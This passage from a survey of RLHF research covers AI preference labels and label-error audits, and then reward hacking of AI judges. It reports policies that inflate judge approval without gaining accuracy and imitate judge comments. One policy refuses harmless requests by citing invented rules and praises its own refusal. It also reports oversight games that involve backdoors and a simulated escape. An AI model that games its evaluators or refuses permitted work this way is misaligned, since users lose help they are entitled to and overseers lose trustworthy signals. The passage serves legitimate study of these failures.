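One possible problem with simple pooling is that adding AI labels reduces random noise but not bias. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs and an AI labeler prefers it in 65%. An estimate of people's preference from 100,000 AI labels would be very precise but about ten points too high. An estimate from 1,000 human labels would center on 55%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

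A developer can combine the two by having the AI label the same 1,000 pairs as the people, measuring the gap between their figures, and subtracting it from the AI's figure for the full dataset. If the AI and the people disagree on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, the same as 1,300 human labels would give. If they disagree on 12%, the standard error is about 1.0 points, the same as 2,250 human labels would give. So the AI labels save a lot of human work only where they agree closely with people.

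*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as the textbook, describes recent work on more general versions of this problem. That work combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data, and proves guarantees for recovering preferences that match people's.

Current models still disagree with human labels fairly often. In a test reported in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), three open models agreed with the human choice on 61% to 65% of the test pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. One of the three had trained on HH-RLHF's training pairs. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 64% of the coding votes in AURA's tests. These rates look low, but annotators often disagree with one another on the older datasets too. A developer can't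 tell from an agreement rate alone whether the model or the person made the mistake on a particular pair.

### An audit of HH-RLHF

Song and colleagues at Google looked for such mistakes directly. Their preprint describes a method for finding labels that conflict with the labels on similar records. Each record contains a conversation, two possible replies and the human choice between them.

For each record, the method finds the 15 others with the most similar prompts. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, reads the record and gives a probability to the reply that the person chose. It then does this again 15 times, each time with one of the similar records and its human label in the prompt as an example. The influence of neighbor $j$ on record $i$ is

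$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(\text{human choice}_i \mid \text{record}_i, \text{neighbor}_j) - \log P(\text{human choice}_i \mid \text{record}_i)$$

If the neighbor lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its influence is −0.69. Song and colleagues averaged the influence of all 15 neighbors and compared that average with the same average for the neighbors themselves. They flagged the 450 of 8,552 test records whose scores were farthest from the median in either direction.

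Scores at either extreme are suspicious. A very negative score means that the human choice looks implausible once the model is given examples of how people labeled similar records. A very positive score usually means that the choice looked implausible without the examples, and that they made it only somewhat more likely.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then arbitrated by comparing each flagged record with the neighbor that contradicted it most and deciding whether either label was objectively wrong. In one case, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The human label favored a reply suggesting that the user try driving first to find out. The other reply advised against driving drunk and suggested a bus or an Uber. Gemini reasonably judged the label wrong.

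The audit reports 191 confirmed errors and says that 31.5% of flagged records were at fault. These figures seem to conflict, since 191 is about 42% of 450. The difference arises because Gemini could blame the neighbor as well as the flagged record:

| Result on the test split | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged records | 450 |
| Comparisons with a usable verdict | 448 |
| Comparisons in which Gemini found a wrong label | 172 |
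| Flagged records at fault (31.5% of 448) | about 141 |
| Other records that Gemini blamed only as neighbors | about 50 |
| Confirmed errors | 191 |

When Song and colleagues put randomly chosen records through the same comparison, Gemini judged 18.4% of the labels wrong. It rejected the labels of flagged records about 1.7 times as often, so flagging was a useful but modest improvement over random selection. If the 18.4% rate held for the whole test split, Gemini would reject about 1,570 labels, and only about 9% of them would be in the flagged records. The 191 confirmed errors are therefore not an estimate of the total in the test split. Either nearly a fifth of the split's labels are wrong, or Gemini rejects too many correct ones.

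The 31.5% rate also means most flags were false alarms by Gemini's standard, so reversing every flagged label without arbitration would have created more errors than it fixed.

The approach worked better on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single answers from 0 to 4. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged comparisons and 4 of 70 random ones. For example, a rater gave the top score to an answer that listed articles on road-reporting systems, though Song and colleagues couldn't verify that the articles existed. A similar answer with unverifiable statistics got a 1. Song and colleagues suggest that made-up information can fool raters who look at one answer at a time when it is fluent and well formatted.

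### What counts as a confirmed error

Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same 448 comparisons. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of them, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three models agreed on only 48%.

If the three had made their decisions independently at those rates, they would all have agreed by chance on about a third of the comparisons:

$$0.384 \times 0.350 \times 0.252 + 0.616 \times 0.650 \times 0.748 \approx 0.33$$

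The observed 48% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Song and colleagues think the models differ mainly in how readily they call a label wrong. If that were the only difference, Llama would reject every label that Claude rejected, and Gemini would reject every label that Llama rejected. All three would then reject the same 25.2% of labels and accept the same 61.6%, so they would agree on about 87%. Since they agree on far fewer, they probably also disagree about which labels are wrong. Some of this disagreement may come from individual models being inconsistent, since an arbitrator that judged 99 training comparisons twice changed its verdict on 9.

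The number of confirmed errors therefore depends heavily on which models must confirm them. Gemini's verdicts alone give 191, or 2.2% of the test split. At least two of the three models agree on 118, including about 20 labels that Gemini had left unchanged. All three agree on 38, or 0.4%.

As a further check, Song and colleagues asked the three open models which reply they preferred. The models rejected 73% to 83% of the human labels that Gemini had called wrong, and 87% to 95% of those that all three arbitrators had called wrong. They rejected 35% to 39% of labels overall, and 53% to 61% of those that Gemini had examined and accepted. The second range is the fairer baseline, because the flagging step selects records whose labels look odd to a language model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the arbitrators may just share the same preferences.

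Evidence from training is harder to explain as Gemini's opinion alone. Gemini confirmed 3,873 label errors in the training split. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the uncorrected data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Near the end of training, the model agreed with the human choice on 71% of a clean sample but only 41% of the confirmed errors, although it had trained on those labels too. Many of those labels must therefore conflict with what the model learned from the rest of the data, or with preferences it already had.

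Correcting the labels made little difference to overall accuracy. On the original test labels, the model scored 68.45% without cleaning and 68.96% after Song and colleagues reversed or dropped Gemini's confirmed errors in the training data. A second run on the corrected data, with an earlier version of the training code, scored 68.55%. Deleting almost all the flagged records without arbitration gave 68.79%. Differences this small could come from variation between runs.

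The improvement was clearer on the 142 test records whose labels Gemini had marked for reversal. Training on the corrected labels raised accuracy on these records by an average of 3.6 points, over five runs with each version of the data. But Gemini chose the corrections in both the training and test data, so the gain partly reflects how well the model learned Gemini's preferences.

### Wrong labels in RewardBench

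*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* instead compares how often stronger and weaker models agree with a label. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones, so if they agree less often, the label may be wrong.

For model $m$ with ability $\theta_m$, the method assumes that the probability of agreeing with the label on item $i$ is

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

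where $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The value $c_i$ is the probability of agreement for a very weak model, and $d_i$ is the probability for a very strong one. The method fits each item once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flags it if the second version fits better.

When $a_i = 1$, $b_i = 0$, $c_i = 0.5$ and $d_i = 1$, the probability of agreeing with the label rises from 56% for a weak model ($\theta = -2$) to 94% for a strong one ($\theta = 2$). If $d_i = 0$ instead, it falls from 44% for the weak model to 6% for the strong one.

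One flagged item in RewardBench asks about business etiquette in Japan. The answer labeled as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, which reverses the usual norm. The other answer is short but accurate. The label came from an AI judge. RewardBench took this pair from a set in which GPT-4 had scored the preferred answers 7 or 8 out of 10 and the others 5 or 6. GPT-4 apparently preferred the longer answer and missed the false claim.

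Errors are much more common in some parts of the benchmarks than in others. The table shows the share of analyzed items that the method flagged:

| Section | Main basis for the labels | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | Unit tests and checked mathematics | under 1% |
| RM-Bench, hard mathematics | Known answers | 3% |
| RewardBench, safety | Whether the model should refuse | 4% |
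| RewardBench, hard chat | GPT-4 scores and deliberately misleading pairs | 10% |
| RewardBench, chat | Preferences from existing chatbot tests | 13% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Programs that check one requirement | 21% |
| RM-Bench, hard chat | Errors planted in one answer | 32% |

Even an automatic check can produce a bad label. A program can confirm that an answer follows a formatting rule, but the answer may be worse in every other respect.

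A flagged label may still be correct, because strong models can all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same statistical pattern as a bad label. The method flagged 6 of 165 items in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that experts had written and checked. The 95% precision among the 200 strongest flags measures agreement with GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each label. Removing GPT-5.4 from the models that generate the flags hardly changed the ranking, but this can't rule out a bias that GPT-5.4 shares with the others. People also reviewed the stronger flags by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when neither answer was clearly better.

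### When the auditor is right and the label is wrong

Wrong labels can lead a developer who compares two auditors by benchmark score to pick the worse one. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. A perfect auditor would disagree with all of them and score 90%. A second auditor gets 95% of the correctly labeled pairs right but makes the same mistake as the labelers on every mislabeled pair. It would score 95.5%, although its true accuracy is only 85.5%.

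On preference items whose labels the item-response audit flagged as suspect, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a leading reward model, agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen benchmark items during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which. This appears to be the same model that scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, so that score may overstate how good it is.

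Label errors also mean that a low score doesn't always indicate poor judgment. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, some of the plain "correct" answers are too short to be useful. In one flagged item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The "correct" answer only restates the task in a sentence, while the "wrong" one contains a working program, so an auditor that prefers the program loses a point. But in mathematics, the method flagged only 3% of the hard items, so label errors can't explain why the best reward model of 2024 did much worse than guessing there.

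Asking another AI to settle such cases doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4 helped create the bad label on the Japan question, and the three newer arbitrators of HH-RLHF often disagreed with one another. Even when they agree, they may share a preference that people don't have (see "Do more judges, other developers' models or debate remove shared errors?").

A developer could test an arbitrator by having people review a mix of labels it accepted and labels it rejected, without telling them which are which. For factual claims, the reviewers would need to check sources. When several careful reviewers still disagree about which answer is better, neither label is an error. If six out of ten prefer the first answer, a soft label of 0.6 describes their preferences better than a forced choice.

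## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an AI judge?

An audit that only counts a reward model's errors has no effect on the policy. But if the auditor's verdicts change the reward, as in Xu and colleagues' router, training pushes the policy toward answers the auditor accepts, whether or not they are good. The auditor's accuracy on a fixed set of answers then predicts its performance during training less well, because the policy's answers change. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or falls.

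The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI judge supplies the whole reward. Training puts less pressure on an auditor that decides only some of the verdicts, but these experiments didn't measure how much that helps.

### Self-play against a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small open models on their own verdicts, a form of self-play. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school math problems from GSM8K, then judged them without a reference solution. For each problem, Zhou paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted answer. Zhou ran this cycle twice.

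Zhou's hidden anchor is a program that checks final answers against the known ones. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by having it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. The judge was also poor from the start, accepting 96.4% of the correct answers but also 65.1% of the wrong ones. As a result, 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 97% of those it rejected.

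These figures help explain why training didn't improve accuracy. If Zhou had paired accepted and rejected answers at random, about 70% of the pairs would have contained two wrong answers. A pair like that can only teach the model which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. The real share may well be higher, because both answers in a pair address the same question, and a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

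The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than the ones it had accepted before, so the policy hadn't simply learned to write more. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the pairs. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. When the judge chose the pairs, its acceptance rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

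### How far approval can drift from accuracy

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and $f$ its false-positive rate. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, this gives $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$, which matches the acceptance rate that Zhou measured. Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap between approval and truth:

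$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap,

$$p - a \le 1 - a$$

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it has to hold for any judge, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. The experiments do show how close training can bring the gap to its limit. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points:

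| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

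The limits use accuracy before training, which works only if accuracy doesn't fall.

When the policy could reason, the gap was much smaller because the policy gave fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them. A developer who tests a judge on easy problems could therefore find that its acceptance rate is close to the policy's accuracy, and later find that it accepts errors just as readily on harder problems.

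The hacking occurred in only three of the five runs that used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In those three, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two showed no inflation. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which was a much stricter judge of its own answers and accepted only 13% of the wrong ones before training.

### The same wrong answers convince other judges

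If the policy had learned a quirk of its own judge, a different model should have caught the errors. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to judges that had played no part in it. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
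| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, accepting only if all three do | 43.8 | 55.2 |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the panel's rate rose to 65%.

The panel combines models from three developers and uses the strictest possible rule, yet it did hardly better than Llama alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. Even that rate would have been high, because two of the three judges each accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers.

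Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. The most plausible wrong answers would pass whether the panel required one vote, a majority or all three. The proof covers every rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection. It doesn't cover judges that test an answer in some other way, such as by running code (see "Do more judges, other developers' models or debate remove shared errors?").

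Best-of-$n$ sampling can also exploit a judge, without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and ran unit tests on all of them. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points above the true pass rate. When the judge selected one of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the selected programs passed the tests only slightly more often (29% versus 27%).

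Some judges' acceptance rates on these programs depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B had 16 programs to choose from, its acceptance rate was 11 points below the true pass rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a more lenient one. The programs were the same in both cases, so a developer who tuned the prompt until the acceptance rate looked reasonable would have learned little about how well the judge could tell good programs from bad ones.

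### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers the policy wrote after training, even when told to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer if uncertain. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was in the prompt the whole time.

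That comparison used 128 problems, and the policy got roughly 90 wrong, so 1.2% is about one accepted error. But the false-positive rate was also about 1% in a larger test, where the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers. In that test, the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers.

The rate is low because a judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If $s$ is the share of these problems that the judge solves correctly, then

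$$f \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems as a judge, so the rate can be at most 7%. The actual rate is lower because two wrong solutions often end in different numbers. The 71.9% rate under the earlier instruction is far above this limit, which Zhou takes as evidence that the policy's answer was influencing the judge.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer independently, but the judge probably also did more reasoning. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge working alone, but only 21% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning, and a fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

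Zhou also used the judge's independent solutions as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The method fails if the judge can't do the task. On the coding problems, having Qwen3-1.7B commit to a solution before judging increased the gap under best-of-16 selection from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the method reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points.

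That limits its value for audits. If a judge solves 93% of the problems and the policy solves 21%, the developer could train the policy directly on the judge's solutions. Developers most need an auditor on tasks that no available model solves reliably, where the bound offers little protection. Open-ended requests are also a problem, because two good essays won't match. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests for such tasks, but didn't try it. The policies in these experiments were also small (at most 14 billion parameters), and the largest effects appeared only with reasoning suppressed.

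### Does the judge's lead over the policy matter?

A policy might easily fool a judge because the judge is inaccurate, or because the policy has become more capable than the judge. The difference matters to a developer who wants to keep using the same judge as an auditor while training stronger policies. If the judge is hard to fool because it is more capable than the policy, it will become less reliable as the policies improve.

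Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a contest between an overseer and an opponent. They use Elo ratings, which predict the result of a chess game from the difference between the players' ratings. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ in a particular game and the opponent has $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

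The chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the opponent is 400 points ahead. Each model gets separate ratings as overseer and opponent. Engels and colleagues relate both to the model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They treat each game rating as flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once more ability no longer helps.

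The study tested oversight in four games, including one where the overseer had to find a backdoor that the opponent had hidden in a program, and one where a judge had to decide which of two debaters was right. Against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight would succeed an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, wherever that improves the odds. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

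A lead in general ability wasn't equally useful in all four games. In debate and the escape simulation, more capable overseers did better, but more capable opponents hardly did. In those two games, the overseer's ability alone predicts the result almost as well as the gap between the two models' abilities. With backdoors, greater ability helped the opponent much more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to play these roles and didn't train any opponent against its overseer, so the estimates don't directly measure judge hacking.

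Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a policy against a weaker judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their experiments at Google DeepMind used much more capable models than Zhou's. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an unchanging judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The judge assessed each answer eight times, and the reward was the fraction of those times it judged the answer correct.

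Training at first improved the policy's accuracy on validation problems, which peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded with the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones fell steadily. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and had no obvious reason to stop training at the peak.

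Kenton and colleagues found that the policy had learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge, use authoritative language and claim that problems were flawed. About 90% of answers imitated the judge by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict therefore offers no protection if the policy can influence how carefully the judge reasons.

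When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to hack it faster. They write that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening the judge lowers both its accuracy and its strength relative to the policy, so this experiment can't show which of the two matters.

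One defense adds a critic that argues against each answer before the judge decides. The same model plays and trains in both roles, and the critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the answer. With this defense, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up after peaking at 74.7% instead of declining. This closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary judge training and training with the answer key.

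The critic could also hack the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was correct. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. In early experiments, a critic that didn't train alongside the policy gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. Audits that add a critic to a judge and leave both unchanged while the policy learns may have the same problem.

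### Twelve combinations of policy and judge

An experiment has to vary the policy and the judge independently to separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its lead over the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with each of four judges that had 1.5 to 7 billion. Three more judges were paired with only the smaller policy, and one judge with 0.6 billion parameters with only the larger, for 12 combinations in total. Each combination had two to four training runs. Wang reports that an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted the paper under his direction, and that he checked the figures and numbers.

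The policies trained on GSM8K with GRPO and no KL penalty. The judge read the question and the answer and had to reply yes or no without reasoning first. Wang computed the reward from the probabilities of those replies. To count false positives, he set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers before training.

Because the judges started with different false-positive rates, Wang measures how much of the remaining room for error the policy exploited. If $f_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $f$ the rate later on, the fooled fraction is

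$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller policy, the false-positive rate rose from 26.5% to about 86%, so $h$ is about 0.81. Wang measures the depth of hacking by averaging $h$ over steps 101 to 150, and its speed by counting the steps before $h$ passes a threshold.

The judge's accuracy is measured as AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Wang defines the judge's lead as

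$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{policy accuracy}}{1-\text{policy accuracy}}$$

Two planned comparisons went against the explanation that a greater lead protects the judge. In the first, planned before the runs with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy was trained against that judge and the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the greater lead, 2.40 compared with 1.49, so $h$ should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 with it. But $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with that judge and 90 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. In the second comparison, $h$ reached 0.5 after 19 steps with the judge that had the greater lead and 37 with the other.

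Across all 12 combinations, the judge's accuracy had the stronger relationship with hacking. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Correlation with the judge's AUC | Correlation with the judge's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of hacking | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Steps until $h$ reached 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

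Policies exploited more accurate judges less deeply, and this is the only one of the four correlations whose interval excludes zero. The differences between the correlations are too uncertain to show that accuracy matters more than the lead. For depth, the difference is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00.

More runs of the same 12 combinations wouldn't fully solve this. With only two policies, the lead is nearly the judge's AUC on a different scale, minus a constant that differs between the smaller and larger policy, so the two measures tend to move together. The combinations also share judges and policies, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. Finally, the lead compares skill at judging with skill at solving, which may not be the comparison that matters.

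The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Wang tested only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved 58.5% of the test problems, about the same as the policy's 61%. The results gave no sign that a smaller judge is easier to hack, but the comparison judge had already reached a fooled fraction of 0.965, which left almost no room for a worse result.

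Wang's results don't contradict those of Kenton and colleagues, but they show that choosing an auditor by size alone is risky. Although the policy exploited the larger judge less deeply within each model family, judges of similar size from different families varied widely. With the smaller policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge.

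Average accuracy on the held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any combination, and it collapsed under weak judges. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge, it fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept practically every answer. A limit based on starting accuracy fails here because accuracy fell during training. Zhou's formula would cap the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy at 67 points if accuracy stayed at 33%, but the gap reached about 98.

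The judge accounts for only part of the missing improvement. When Wang based the reward on the answer key instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have been unable to learn much in such a short run under any reward.

Accuracy on the training samples could also have misled a developer. It rose early in training in 11 of the 12 combinations, even with judges that the policy was learning to fool. Wang examined four of these cases and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like its most likely answer, whose accuracy had hardly changed.

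Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

### When nobody can check the answer

Zhou, Kenton and Wang could all compare approval with an answer key, but general requests don't have one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) follow Gao and colleagues and use a stronger model's scores instead. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scores answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, used those judges to train policies, and tracked how the gold judge scored the policies' answers.

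Some of the smaller judges output a score directly, while others reason first and were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The policies were Llama 3.1 8B and two other small open models.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked the reward. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and declined later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a KL penalty.

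With judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table compares five judges. Agreement with the gold judge is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
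|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how well it worked in training. The judge with the highest agreement led to hacking, while the one with the lowest produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. Judges trained on shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, generally produced policies with lower gold scores.

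Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge too. A developer who had only these scores might miss this and conclude that reasoning judges solve the problem. The policy refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success, cited an invented rule against them, and then added text that praised the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout. These refusals were a way to win approval, unlike refusals that a policy copies from its judge (see "Which of a judge's errors does the trained model inherit?").

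The policy never trained directly against the gold judge. It found a weakness in a small judge that had learned to reason like the gold judge, and the gold judge had the same weakness. The gold judge's reasoning may have made such a difference because a small judge that copies more of it may also copy more of the gold judge's weaknesses, making a trick that works on one more likely to work on the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. They did rewrite the gold judge's prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this particular strategy, but it still failed to detect the strategy.

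The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a model from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder general prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It used a related strategy, inventing extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had asked for them.

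This weakens any claim that an audit improved a policy if the only evidence is another language model's preference. Xu and colleagues' routing gains on an earlier version of Arena-Hard are an example. Nothing suggests that their policies used such tricks, but the benchmark score alone couldn't have ruled them out. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the policy's outputs.

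## Do more judges, other developers' models or debate remove shared errors?

A second judge catches a wrong answer only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Suppose two judges each accept 30% of wrong answers, and a developer rewards only the answers that both accept. If their errors are independent, 9% of the wrong answers get through. If both accept exactly the same wrong answers, 30% get through and the second judge has added nothing except cost. For the cases in between, let $f$ be each judge's false-positive rate and $\phi$ the correlation between their errors on wrong answers:

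$$P(\text{both accept}) = f^2 + \phi f(1-f)$$

With $\phi = 0.4$, this gives 17.4%. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall by 21 points, and the correlation removes 40% of that reduction. Requiring two approvals also rejects more right answers. If each judge accepts 90% of them and errs independently, both accept only 81%.

Zhou's panel of judges from three developers did barely better than its strictest member alone, but the policy had been trained against one of the three. Most other measurements use fixed sets of answers, with no model being optimized to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

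### How often models pick the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the gap is large.

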